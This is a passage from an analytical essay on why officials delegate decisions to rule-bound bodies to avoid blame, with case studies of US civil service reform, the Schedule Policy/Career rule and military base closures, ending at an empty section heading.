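# Blame avoidance and political cover: why officials hand decisions to rule-bound bodies, and whether leaders would accept AI that can refuse them

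## Why officials hand over decisions they could keep

In the early 1980s Social Security, the public pension programme of the United States, came within months of being unable to pay full benefits. The remedies were higher taxes and lower pensions, and anyone who proposed either could expect to lose votes at the next election. A bipartisan commission that included some elected politicians was given the task of finding a package, and Congress based a law on its recommendations in 1983. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, the political scientist Kent Weaver (2013) counts this among the notable successes of commissions that spare politicians a painful choice. The law stabilised the programme's finances for several decades, though the commission came very close to failing.

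Political scientists use blame avoidance to explain why officials hand over decisions they could keep. It means acting to escape blame for losses, even when that requires giving up credit or control. Governments leave interest rates to central banks, disputes over rights to courts and yearly pension increases to formulas. Each time, an official gives up some discretion, the freedom to decide each case as they like, to a rule-bound body. Such a body is an agency, commission, court or automated system that decides by published criteria rather than a leader's wishes. A law-following AI, an AI agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user orders them, would be a new candidate for this role. A leader who finds a commission's refusals useful might or might not feel the same about a machine's.

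### Voters and allies

Delegation means giving another person, body or system authority over a decision one could have kept. Leaders often delegate for reasons unrelated to blame, such as when a health minister saves time by letting hospitals buy their own bandages. Delegation gives a leader political cover when it protects him by letting him present the decision as someone else's. The protection is seldom complete, because he chose the delegate or approved its rules. The blame that still reaches him is called residual blame. He may also openly or quietly keep an override, which is a power to reverse or bypass the delegate's decision.

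Leaders use political cover with two audiences, voters and their own side. Blame shifting moves voters' anger over a decision from the leader to the delegate. Deflecting demands lets leaders use a body's refusal to turn down allies, donors or relatives without refusing them in person. Suppose a donor asks a governor for a road contract. The governor thinks the donor's firm builds bad roads but would like to keep the donor. If a procurement board with published criteria rejects the bid, the governor can commiserate with the donor, and voters may never hear about it. Such requests are frequent under patronage, the practice of giving jobs, contracts or favours in return for political support, because many people then believe that the leader owes them something.

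Shifting public blame to a rule-bound body and using that body as an excuse with allies can fail separately. Most voters have only a vague idea of who decided what, so they may believe the body made a decision if its name is on the announcement. A donor who has known the governor for twenty years has a good idea whether the governor could have intervened. An override that the public never notices can therefore ruin the excuse given to allies while still letting the governor shift public blame.

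### Why blame outweighs credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for good things. Until the 1980s, most students of Congress had assumed that politicians win re-election mainly by claiming credit. Weaver reasoned that voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains, a tendency he calls negativity bias. His later essay distinguishes between people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called loss aversion, and their tendency to pay more attention to negative information.

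A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Imagine a reform that takes $100 from each of a thousand people and gives $110 to each of another thousand. By simple addition the public gains $10,000. But if a lost dollar moves a voter twice as strongly as a gained one, the reform produces 200 units of resentment for every 110 of gratitude, and a politician who wants to survive will look for a way not to be its author. (The factor of two is only for illustration. Any factor above 1.1 gives the same answer.)

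According to the economist Twight's (1991) summary of the argument in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, blame avoidance should dominate when a policy brings high net costs to one part of a politician's constituency and high net benefits to another. When hardly anyone loses, the politician has little reason not to claim the credit.

The 1986 article sets out eight strategies:

- Limit the agenda: keep the painful choice from coming up at all.
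- Redefine the issue: find an option that spreads the losses thinly or makes them hard to see.
- Throw good money after bad: spend to spare people a loss, even when the policy is failing.
- Pass the buck: make someone else take the costly decision.
- Find a scapegoat: say that somebody else caused the trouble.
- Jump on the bandwagon: desert an unpopular position and join the popular side.
- Circle the wagons: get as many politicians as possible to share the decision, so that no one of them stands out.
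- "Stop me before I kill again": take away one's own power to choose.

A politician who passes the buck hands over authority before a decision is made and may quite like the result, whereas a scapegoat is blamed for a decision already made, often by others. When politicians pass the buck to a commission, as Weaver describes it, the members strike a deal in private, away from the pressure to stake out party positions. Leaders of both parties then endorse the deal, or at least don't block it. Sometimes Congress lets the recommendations take effect automatically unless it votes them down, so that a legislator can complain about an outcome he did nothing to prevent.

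Weaver also thinks that commissions fail far more often than they succeed. When President George W. Bush appointed one on Social Security in 2001, its members had to accept five of his principles in advance. Democrats said Bush had stacked the commission, and its members offered several options instead of one recommendation because they feared giving opponents a target before the 2002 elections. Weaver thinks commissions work best when the parties are not far apart on substance and mainly need a shared "fig leaf" against voters' anger over cutbacks. When the parties disagree deeply, neither will risk a body that might choose the other side's policy.

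In the strategy called "Stop me before I kill again," a politician limits his own choices because he expects to do something he thinks wrong if he remains free to do it. The name echoes a murderer's plea for the police to catch him. Suppose the politician believes pensions should rise only as fast as prices. If a larger increase comes to a vote a month before an election, he will vote for it to avoid being accused of robbing the elderly. His best chance of getting the policy he prefers is to prevent the vote.

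This helps explain indexing, the practice of tying a payment or tax threshold to a measure such as prices. In 1972 Congress arranged for Social Security benefits to rise automatically with inflation, although voting for increases had been popular. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver examined debates over indexing in six areas, including food stamps, the minimum wage, dairy price supports and congressional pay. He argues that politicians often gave up chances to claim credit because they worried more about being blamed for unpopular decisions and outcomes.

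Formulas can also shield politicians from blame for cuts they want. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, describes rules that cut pensions, or slow their growth, when people live longer or the economy weakens. These rules spare politicians from casting unpopular votes for the losses. In law, they may look identical to a price index adopted to stop legislators from outbidding each other with generous increases.

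Twight argues that blame avoidance is not always politicians' dominant motive. She traced American policy on asbestos from the 1920s to the 1980s. People knew of its dangers from at least the mid-1930s, yet the government mainly promoted the industry well into the 1970s. In her account, politicians claim credit openly while the victims are dispersed and badly informed. As evidence of harm builds up, they claim it more discreetly, before narrower audiences, and they turn to avoiding blame once they can no longer hide the harm from the general public. They can delay that point by giving laws misleading names, concealing costs and spreading losses thinly. Her correction seems fair, because negativity bias operates only on losses that people can see, and a politician doesn't need a buffer against blame until somebody notices the damage.

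### Two parts of blame and three ways to reduce it

*Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, gives the usual definition of blame as a combination of perceived avoidable harm and perceived responsibility at a given time. Officials can therefore try to avoid blame by persuading people that no harm occurred, that it was unavoidable, or that they were not responsible for it.

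Christopher Hood sorts the methods of avoiding blame into three types, a typology that many later scholars use. Presentational strategies rely on argument, spin, apology or silence. With agency strategies, officials change who is responsible by delegating, reorganising, or sharing the task with enough partners that nobody can say who was in charge. ("Agency" here refers to who acts, so the delegate need not be a government agency.) With policy strategies, they choose rules and procedures, such as a formula or a standard protocol, that leave little personal judgment to criticise. Handing a decision to a rule-bound body combines the last two, because the leader can say that he did not decide and the body can say that it only applied the criteria.

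Hood and colleagues tracked daily press coverage of scandals involving four heads of government (Bill Clinton, Tony Blair, Bertie Ahern of Ireland and Jean Chrétien of Canada). Across 106 responses, the leaders tended to some extent to retreat in stages. They first denied the problem, then denied responsibility for it, and accepted responsibility when the other positions had become untenable. Only their personal statements had a systematic effect on the next day's level of blame. This gives officials some reason to arrange responsibility in advance rather than count on talking their way out of blame later. The evidence is only indirect, because the accusations were about personal conduct, where advance arrangements would have been little help. It also covers only four leaders.

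### Fiorina's legislators

Morris Fiorina, a political scientist who studies Congress, turned the same idea into a model of why legislators create regulatory agencies. Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982), in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, lay out its assumptions. A legislator who is ready to vote for a regulation must choose between writing a precise statute for the courts to enforce and setting up an agency to enforce it. He knows exactly whom the regulation will help and hurt. With the statute, he gets all the approval of the winners and all the anger of the losers, while an agency would absorb some of each.

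If a regulation generates credit B and blame C, a legislator who writes it into statute gets B − C. If he delegates it to an agency that absorbs a share b of the credit and a share c of the blame, he gets (1 − b)B − (1 − c)C. He prefers the agency when cC > bB, that is, when it takes more blame than credit away from him. Suppose B is 10, C is 8, and the agency absorbs a quarter of the credit and three quarters of the blame. The statute then leaves him with 2 and the agency with 5.5, so he delegates. If the two shares are reversed, the agency leaves him with −3.5, so he writes the statute.

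The legislator's shares of credit and blame depend on who is paying attention. An organised industry knows which committee gave it a favour, so the legislator keeps its gratitude even when an agency delivers the benefit. Scattered consumers who each pay a few dollars more may never trace the cost past the agency. Delegation therefore suits legislators best when the winners are organised and the losers are dispersed. When the losers are organised and the winners dispersed, the model predicts a precise statute, because the losers would trace the cost to the legislators anyway. It also predicts that legislators will favour agencies when a regulation imposes net costs on most of their districts. Fiorina wryly concluded that wide support in Congress for a new agency should make people suspicious of its benefits.

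Legislators have two further reasons to hand decisions to agencies. Agency officials do not stand for election and can tolerate more discontent than legislators can. A legislator can also attack an agency he created in public, then earn constituents' personal thanks by helping them with their complaints against it.

Aranson and colleagues argue that a rival candidate would seldom benefit from exposing the trick, because the losers would have to be sensitive to small changes in their welfare or the stakes would have to be large. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on voters shifting their anger to the delegate, which experiments and surveys can test.

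Legislators often do not know whom a regulation will hurt, and organised groups may want incompatible things from it, so legislators may delegate in order to stay vague. Suppose Congress could set the limit for a pollutant anywhere from zero to 20 parts per billion. If it leaves the choice to an agency, and every level is equally likely, the expected limit is 10. Legislators who like a gamble will prefer this to a law that sets the limit at 10, because each side can still hope to win. Something similar happened in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. One representative complained that members were voting for the same phrase because they believed it meant opposite things.

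### The strength of tied hands

A politician may also give up freedom to get his way, rather than to be rid of something. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the owner would sell for $16,000. Any price in between suits both of them, and each knows that the other could give way. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would now leave him $3,000 behind instead of $2,000 ahead, so the owner has to believe his refusal, and the buyer can get the house for $16,000.

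This works only if the other side can see the constraint and cannot undo it. If the owner suspects the third party is a friend who will forgive the bet, the bet gives the buyer no advantage.

In *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), the political scientist James Vreeland argues that Uruguay's government wanted the International Monetary Fund's conditions more than its money. The Fund lends to countries on conditions about economic policy, and governments usually turn to it because they are short of foreign currency. Uruguay signed an agreement in 1990 although its reserves were comparatively strong. The agreement committed its new president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, to what he already wanted to do, which was to cut the deficit and reform the public sector, but his party had no majority in the legislature. In Vreeland's account, the agreement made reforms harder for opponents to block, because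 they would also be rejecting the Fund, which would send a bad signal to creditors and investors.

Vreeland only infers the motive from the odd timing and the domestic politics, and a government may want good standing with creditors for its own sake. The pressure also did not overcome all opposition. Uruguayans repealed central parts of Lacalle's privatisation law in a referendum in December 1992. Still, an outside constraint can be as useful to a leader who wants a policy as to one who wants to escape a decision. A minister who says "the Fund insists" may be telling voters whom to blame, telling opponents that resistance is useless, or both.

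### Telling blame avoidance from its rivals

Officials also have respectable reasons to delegate. Specialists know more about drug trials or radio frequencies than legislators do, and a legislature doesn't have time to settle every detail. Aranson and colleagues call these managerial explanations and doubt them. They argue that members of Congress willingly take on tedious work for individual constituents, and that a wish to save effort doesn't explain why Congress delegates some matters and keeps others. The second objection seems weak, since a busy legislator would naturally keep the simple matters and delegate the technical ones.

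Officials may also hand over decisions to make their promises more believable. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break that promise before an election, and people who foresee this will not believe it. An independent central bank makes the promise more credible. William Landes and Richard Posner applied similar logic to political bargains, as Aranson and colleagues recount. They argued that interest groups will pay more for a law that lasts, so legislators gain from independent courts that uphold old bargains against later majorities.

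Officials often have more than one of these motives, but each predicts different choices. Suppose two decisions are equally difficult technically, but one hands out benefits and the other imposes losses. An official who lacks expertise or time would send both to the agency, while one who wants to avoid blame would send away the losses and announce the benefits himself. Looking at what the delegate adds also helps separate the motives. An index that raises pensions with prices saves legislators' time but contains no specialist's judgment about any particular case, so a need for expertise cannot be the main reason for adopting one.

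Another clue to a government's motives is how openly it explains the effects of a rule. Weaver notes a contradiction in the appeal of automatic pension rules. Technocrats like them as a signal to workers to save more and retire later, which has to be clear to do any good. Politicians like them partly because tying benefits to future growth and life expectancy obscures how much pensioners will lose. A government that adopts such a rule but is vague about its effects is behaving more like a blame avoider than a planner.

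Blame avoidance does not easily explain why legislators delegate less power to a president of the other party. If they cared only about escaping blame, they should be glad to hand that president painful choices. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, reviews research finding that Congress delegates broadly, and to officials who answer to the president, when one party holds both branches. Under divided government it delegates narrowly and favours officials whom the president cannot control. Legislators also write procedures that give favoured groups a say in what an agency does, so that the original bargain survives. Postell concludes that legislators' behaviour is not fully explained by the "abdication hypothesis", which holds that members of Congress care about re-election and hardly at all about policy once they have delegated it. They seem to want both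 distance from decisions and influence over them.

The override is probably the most telling detail about whether a leader wanted to make a believable promise or to gain cover. A believable promise should be hard to reverse, especially for the leader who makes it, whereas a leader who wants cover needs only to look distant from the decision and is better off able to reverse it if the body's answer becomes inconvenient. The evidence to look for is how hard the founders made the arrangement to reverse when they set it up. A later reversal doesn't settle the leader's motive, because he can bind himself sincerely and then regret it. Germany's pension formulas were in ordinary legislation that a later majority could change. Helmut Kohl's government tied future pensions to life expectancy in 1997, and Gerhard Schröder's government withdrew the rule. In 2004 Schröder's government enacted its own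 automatic formula, and German politicians later softened its cuts as an election approached.

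## US civil service exams and supporters who wanted jobs

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans got federal jobs by helping a party win elections. The president controlled jobs in the executive branch and traded them to members of Congress for support on his bills. The members gave the jobs to party workers, often to satisfy the local bosses who had secured the members' own nominations. A new postmaster or customs clerk kept campaigning for the party and paid it between 2% and 10% of his salary. *Replacing Political Patronage with Merit* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) describes how the party sent each worker a letter with a return envelope, and how those who did not pay lost their jobs. In 1878, federal employees supplied $80,000 of the $106,000 that the Republican Congressional Committee raised for campaigns.

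### What job-seekers cost politicians

There were never enough jobs for all the supporters who wanted them. In 1890, when politicians still filled most posts, the average congressional district had 250 postal workers and some 1,700 applications for their jobs. A congressman who replaced all 250 would still have turned away about 1,450 people, nearly six for each one he placed. Many of them presumably belonged to his own party and thought he owed them something.

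In 1870 James Garfield, then a congressman, complained that a third of members' working hours was hardly enough to deal with requests for government jobs. Senator George Pendleton of Ohio described the White House as "besieged, if not sacked" by applicants. Garfield became president in March 1881. A disappointed office-seeker shot him that July, and he died in September.

The federal government had grown too large for officers to be chosen through personal knowledge of them. It had fewer than 5,000 civilian employees in 1816, about 51,000 in 1871 and 100,000 in 1881. A Senate report of 1882 said that one man could once have known every officer and appointed each on his merits, but that nobody could do so any longer, however gifted or hard-working.

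A politician who gave up patronage on his own would lose his share of the jobs to a rival, and voters would still blame him when the mail came late. He also could not tell a supporter that he had no say in appointments, since both of them knew that he did.

### The Pendleton Act

In 1867 Congressman Thomas Jenckes of Rhode Island proposed exams for every post that didn't need the Senate's approval. He argued that the exams would spare his colleagues countless hours of listening to office-seekers. The House shelved the bill by 72 votes to 66. President Ulysses Grant tried exams under a temporary commission in the early 1870s, until Congress stopped funding the commission.

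The Pendleton Act, which President Chester Arthur signed on 16 January 1883, was far more modest than Jenckes's bill. It set up a three-member Civil Service Commission, with no more than two members from one party, to run competitive exams. Agencies would fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. The Act also made it a crime for politicians to demand party contributions from federal workers.

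At first the exams covered 13,924 of roughly 131,860 posts, or about one in ten. These were 5,652 posts in the departments in Washington, 5,699 in post offices and 2,573 in customs houses. Post offices and customs houses were included only if they had at least fifty employees. The president could add more posts by executive order. In *The Continuing Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees*, Johnson and Libecap (1994) attribute nearly 65% of the growth in coverage between 1884 and 1903 to such orders. By 1921 the system covered 80% of a workforce of 562,252.

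In roughly the first six months, 3,542 people sat the exams and 2,044 reached the pass mark of 65%. The other 1,498 failed, so no politician had to refuse them jobs. Their marks did not depend on family connections. Albania's government has since claimed the same advantage for its AI minister for public procurement.

### Who wanted the law

Johnson and Libecap argue that politicians wanted the law because the growing workforce had made patronage too hard to manage. When there were few employees, a senator could choose them himself and check that they worked for him. Once there were thousands, he had to let local bosses choose, and the workers were grateful to the bosses instead. Merchants complained of mailbags forgotten in locked rooms, and an official inquiry found that the New York customs house had at least 20% too many workers. The president took most of the blame, because voters all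 over the country could hold him responsible. In Fiorina's model, the local boss was a bad delegate because he took the credit for handing out a job and left the president with the blame when the worker did it badly.

Their best evidence is the House vote, which passed the bill 155 to 47. Of the 36 voting members with a large post office or customs house in or near their districts, 35 voted yes. Johnson and Libecap separated the effect of these offices from that of party, and estimated that having one nearby raised the probability of a yes vote by 6 percentage points for Republicans (most of whom supported the bill anyway), 23 for Northern Democrats and 51 for Southern Democrats. They found the same tendency in the 1867 vote on Jenckes's bill. Big cities and populous states also tended to adopt exams for their own employees before smaller ones did.

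It is harder to say how much these politicians wanted to escape their own supporters. A large customs house brought a congressman both crowds of job-seekers and importers with delayed shipments, and the vote doesn't show which group he more wanted to be rid of. Relief from the importers' complaints would have been reason enough to want the law. The American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) summarises research by Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu, who found that taking staffing decisions away from politicians improved public services. Jenckes's remark about wasted hours is better evidence of a wish to deflect demands, because he evidently expected it to win votes.

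The president had another reason to limit patronage. Johnson and Libecap compare him to a monopolist whose product loses value as he sells more of it. A congressman who already had hundreds of appointees to watch over would give up little for one more, so a president with fewer jobs to offer could get more support in Congress for each. Exams would then help him refuse some requests and ask for more in return for granting the rest.

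Legislators may have lost less from reform than they feared. In a 2024 talk described in Stanford CDDRL's *Civil Service Reform and Reelection Rates in the United States*, the political scientist Miriam Golden argued that re-election rates in state legislatures rose as civil service laws reduced patronage. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald offer one reason why members of Congress would give up patronage. According to the history website Bunk's summary of their work, voters increasingly wanted government services, and members could win support by providing them.

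### Garfield's murder and the election of 1882

In *The Power of the People*, the political scientist Sean Theriault (2005) gives voters a larger role in civil service reform. He studies it alongside other issues on which the public and members of Congress disagreed. He finds that members with the least secure seats were the most likely to side with the public, especially when the press was paying attention. On this view, most politicians would have liked to keep their patronage, but the outcry over Garfield's murder made that politically dangerous.

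The timing supports Theriault's account. The federal workforce nearly doubled in the 1870s, but Congress did not act. Pendleton reintroduced his bill in December 1881, five months after the shooting, and Congress still did nothing. Then patronage became a central issue in the elections of autumn 1882, and the Republicans lost the House. The outgoing Congress passed the bill within about two months. Even Democrats who disliked the bill had to worry that opposing it would look like support for the spoils system.

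Public anger explains less of what happened before and after the law passed. Members near the big offices had already favoured reform in 1867, and coverage kept expanding rapidly after 1900, when the reform associations had largely died out. Johnson and Libecap also compared members who had lost their seats, or had not stood again, with those who were coming back. If fear of voters had been decisive, the departing members should have been more likely to vote no. They were slightly more likely to, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Probably many politicians already had their own reasons to want the law, and the election persuaded the rest that they couldn't put it off.

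In *Politician's Dilemma* (1994), Barbara Geddes found that similar reforms in Latin American democracies tended to pass when rival parties held similar shares of patronage. If two parties have 50,000 jobs each, both lose equally by giving them up, and each can win a little credit with voters for doing so. If one party has all 100,000, only that party loses jobs, so it has a strong reason to block the reform.

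The Pendleton Act fits this theory better if politicians were counting the jobs they expected to have rather than the jobs they already held. The parties were closely matched in Congress, but Pendleton, himself a Democrat, said that Republicans controlled about 110,000 posts and that hardly any Democrats held one. Yet House Republicans voted for the bill by 102 to 7, while Democrats split 49 to 39. Republicans feared they would lose the presidency in 1884, as they did, and one Democratic senator suggested calling the measure a bill "to perpetuate in office the Republicans who now control the patronage".

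Johnson and Libecap object that the Act gave nobody tenure, so a new president could still dismiss the Republicans he found in office. This is a good reply to the suspicion that Republicans were just protecting their friends. It weakens Geddes's argument less, because a party that expects to be out of power half the time gives up less by limiting patronage than one that expects to govern permanently. The law also survived a change of government. When the Democratic senator Zebulon Vance tried to repeal it in 1886, the Senate rejected the repeal 33 to 6, with 37 members not voting.

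### The jobs politicians kept

Congress chose carefully which jobs to give up. It gave up clerkships in the big city offices, because those clerks had caused most of the complaints, and in Washington, because clerks there were too far from voters at home to be much use as campaigners. Politicians kept the senior posts, including the postmasterships of the largest cities, as well as the small offices. By 1896 there were 76,000 "fourth-class" postmasterships, part-time jobs in almost every town and village. A congressman could spread these across his district, and a village postmaster had few duties to get wrong.

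Grover Cleveland, who in 1885 became the first Democratic president in a quarter century, protected the exams while still giving jobs to party supporters. He nearly caused a revolt in his own party by refusing to purge Republicans from the posts the exams covered. But his administration also removed, suspended or sought the resignations of 43,087 fourth-class postmasters to make room for Democrats.

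Theodore Roosevelt was equally selective when he brought 15,488 of these postmasterships into the merit system in December 1908. All of them were in fourteen states that had voted Republican in four presidential elections in a row, where the jobs were of little political use to the president. He left those in contested areas for his Republican successor, William Howard Taft, to hand out.

The number of patronage jobs (federal posts outside the merit system) grew from about 118,000 in 1883 to 187,282 in 1913, although their share of all federal posts fell from roughly 90% to 40%. In the 1950s, according to *Personnel Is Policy* (2025), Republicans under President Eisenhower still had around 70,000 jobs to give out and complained that this was too few.

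A president could also appoint a supporter and then extend the merit system to that supporter's post, a practice known as blanketing in. From 1888 the supporter did not have to sit an exam. Between 1884 and 1913, outgoing presidents added 55,287 posts to the system in their last few months in office. These were about 42% of all the posts they added by executive order and a fifth of the system's total growth. Johnson and Libecap think historians have made too much of blanketing in, and some of these additions had other purposes, but 42% is still a large share for the last few months.

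The president's own powers weakened his excuse, because he could remove a post from the merit system or dismiss the person who held it. Whenever the White House changed hands, party workers pressed the new president to use both powers. William McKinley partly gave way and removed from the merit system 9,185 of the posts that Cleveland had added.

In Johnson and Libecap's account, presidents and Congress gradually gave up these powers to reduce the pressure. Employees gained substantial protection from dismissal after 1897. New rules in 1907 barred merit-system employees from active campaigning, and the Hatch Act of 1939 extended the ban to all rank-and-file federal workers. The president's excuse became more believable as his freedom shrank, which fits the theory of tied hands. But the protection that kept him from dismissing a clerk to please a supporter also applied when he wanted the clerk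 gone himself.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Donald Trump's administration has set out to recover some of that freedom. In October 2020, Trump issued an order creating a category called Schedule F for career officials whose work touches on policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), President Joe Biden revoked the order in 2021, Trump revived the category under a new name in January 2025, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, published the final rule in February 2026. On 3 June, Trump signed an order that moved the first posts into the category.

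People in these posts lose the right to appeal against dismissal. They can also no longer take complaints of retaliation for whistleblowing to the Office of Special Counsel, a watchdog outside their own agency. Each agency will hear such complaints itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

The change is smaller than the administration first planned, though its exact size is unclear. OPM had estimated that it could affect up to 50,000 employees. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, puts the June order at over 8,000 employees, while the Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* lists more than 4,800 positions. Several people may hold the same listed position, which would explain some of the gap. The order's 200-page appendix identifies posts by internal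 codes, which makes it hard to check the total or officials' claim that 97% of those affected are in senior grades (Defense One, 2026).

The government's case rests on accountability to voters. In the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump argues that an elected president relies on these officials to carry out his priorities and must be able to remove them for misconduct or poor performance. OPM adds that managers have long struggled to deal with poor performers. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president who fails to deliver but not an official who quietly obstructs him.

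Critics reply that the order reaches well beyond people who make policy. The Partnership for Public Service points out that it covers budget officers, hiring specialists, and the attorneys who determine whether an agency's actions are legal. An attorney who can be fired at any time has a strong reason to find those actions legal. Other critics, quoted in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026), expect politically motivated hiring as well as firing.

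The Pendleton Act changed how people got federal jobs but left the president free to dismiss them. Schedule Policy/Career does nearly the opposite, making officials easier to dismiss. OPM still classes the posts as career positions, and OPM (2026) gives agencies a model policy against political discrimination. On paper, the change gives supporters no new claim to these jobs, but it gives the president more power over officials who might refuse him. A leader who finds refusals useful mainly when they fall on other people would be expected to want such a rule, but so might one who sincerely wants to remove poor performers.

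More conversions seem likely. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reported that by August 2026 agencies were already advertising further posts under the schedule. Opponents are fighting the rule and the orders in court. Their *Amended Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026), filed on 24 June, argues that Trump is stripping employees of protections that Congress gave them. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the schedule itself.

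In a separate set of cases, the administration claims that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, lets him dismiss officials despite civil service law. In October Judge Jesse Furman said that accepting this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another ruling allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). The full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit has agreed to hear a third case, *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, which Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, calls perhaps the most important case for federal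 employees since 1883. If the courts accept the administration's argument, the president may be able to dismiss many of these officials without first moving them into a new schedule.

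## US military base closures

By the 1970s members of Congress had few federal jobs to hand out, but many had a military base in their district to protect. Suppose that closing a base would save $50 million a year and end 5,000 jobs. Each of a hundred million taxpayers would save fifty cents, too little to notice, but the 5,000 workers, and the shopkeepers and landlords who depend on them, would remember which congressman let it happen. Members with bases at risk therefore had good reason to protect one another's bases, as *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood and Siehl, 2004) explains. Other members had little reason to stop them.

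For a long time this hardly mattered, because presidents opened and closed bases almost at will. They could also use closures as a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Closure Flap* (1998) repeats a story that Lyndon Johnson shut installations in New England to punish its members of Congress for opposing the Vietnam War. A 1977 law ended this freedom. According to POGO's *Base Closings Meant to Bypass Politics*, Maine's members pushed for the law to save Loring Air Force Base. One of its sponsors was William Cohen, then a congressman from Maine. Twenty years later, as Secretary of Defense, he pleaded with Congress to let him close bases.

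The 1977 law allowed closures but required the Pentagon to notify Congress before closing any sizeable base and to study the effects on the budget, the local economy, the environment and military strategy. Opponents could go to court and argue that the studies were inadequate. A member of Congress could fight a closure for years by demanding better studies, and the Pentagon closed no major bases between 1977 and 1991.

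By the late 1980s most analysts agreed that the country had more bases than it needed, but members of Congress still distrusted the Pentagon. In 1988 Representative Richard Armey of Texas told the House that administrations of both parties had used closures as leverage over members' votes. Lockwood and Siehl call fear of such pressure a major reason for the elaborate procedure that Congress adopted that year. It cannot be the whole reason. The 1977 law already protected members from punitive closures by making nearly all closures impractical, so they needed a new procedure only if they wanted some bases to close.

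### From the Pentagon's list to closure

The Secretary of Defense appointed the first commission, in 1988, and its recommendations took effect, though some members complained of partisanship. In January 1990 a new secretary, Dick Cheney, tried issuing a list of his own. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, rejected it for including too many bases in Democratic districts and said that only another commission would be fair. Congress created one that November. The procedure, known as Base Realignment and Closure or BRAC, has five steps:

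1. The Pentagon publishes criteria for comparing bases and then proposes a list. Military value counts most. Savings and the effects on local economies come lower. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks the Pentagon's reasoning.
2. An independent commission holds hearings, visits bases and may add or remove names. The president nominates its eight or nine members after consulting congressional leaders, and the Senate confirms them.
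3. The president approves the whole list or returns it with objections. If he also refuses the revised list, the round ends.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. Members cannot amend it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents may need two thirds of both houses.
5. The Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

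A member of Congress with a shipyard on the list can fight at every stage. He can dispute the Pentagon's assessment of the yard, testify for it before the commission and ask the president to send the list back. He can then vote against the list, fairly sure that it will survive. In her 1995 Senate statement *The 1995 Base Closure List*, Feinstein declared her "strong opposition" and urged the president to reject the commission's "hit list". Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania took his objections to the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously in 1994 that courts could not review the closures. Justice David Souter wrote in a concurring opinion that Congress had meant to "bind its hands" so that it could not take the list apart.

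These efforts had some chance of success. The 1991 commission kept open four bases that Cheney wanted to close, including the naval air station on Whidbey Island in Washington state. A member can take credit if his base survives, whether or not his testimony made any difference, and can say he fought for it if it closes.

The House voted against overturning the lists by wide margins, 364 to 60 in 1991 and 345 to 75 in 1995. The 1991 list included Loring, the base that the 1977 law had been meant to save. Most members had no base on the list, and those whose bases had been spared had a reason to leave it alone, since a new list might include their bases. The ban on amendments also stopped members from making their old deals to save each other's bases. In Weaver's terms, members had passed the buck to the commission, and they had also kept themselves from taking the decision back.

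Members of Congress could still claim credit for helping the towns that lost bases. They repeatedly amended the law to give those towns planning help and cheap or free land. This reduced what the Pentagon could earn from selling the bases. The Pentagon first expected $4.1 billion from land sales but by 1994 had cut its estimate to $1.2 billion.

### What the five rounds closed and saved

Congress has authorised five rounds of base closures and realignments. A realignment moves units or staff and usually leaves the base open. The counts below come from GAO's *Military Bases* (2013), and the costs of the first four rounds come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Base Realignment and Closure* (2022).

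| Round | Major bases closed | Closures and realignments of all sizes | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 43 | $2.6 billion |
| 1991 | 26 | 75 | $4.9 billion |
| 1993 | 28 | 163 | $7.2 billion |
| 1995 | 27 | 106 | $6.6 billion |
| 2005 | 24 | 813 | $35.1 billion |

By the Pentagon's figures, the first four rounds cost $21.3 billion and had saved about $23.5 billion by the time the closures were complete. GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005) put the net savings at $28.9 billion through 2003 and about $7 billion a year after that, though it warned that the estimates were imprecise. At that rate, the savings cover the one-time costs in about three years. The 2005 round saves an estimated $3.8 billion a year and will take more than nine years to recover its costs.

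These sums leave out much of the cost of cleaning up fuel, solvents and unexploded shells, which nobody could fully estimate in advance. GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022) found that the Pentagon had spent $64.5 billion on all five rounds by September 2020, $22.8 billion more than it first budgeted. GAO also considered the Pentagon's claim of $12 billion in yearly savings out of date, but officials replied that they couldn't justify the effort of recalculating it. The procedure clearly closed bases that Congress would otherwise have kept, but the size of the savings is much less certain.

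### McClellan and Kelly

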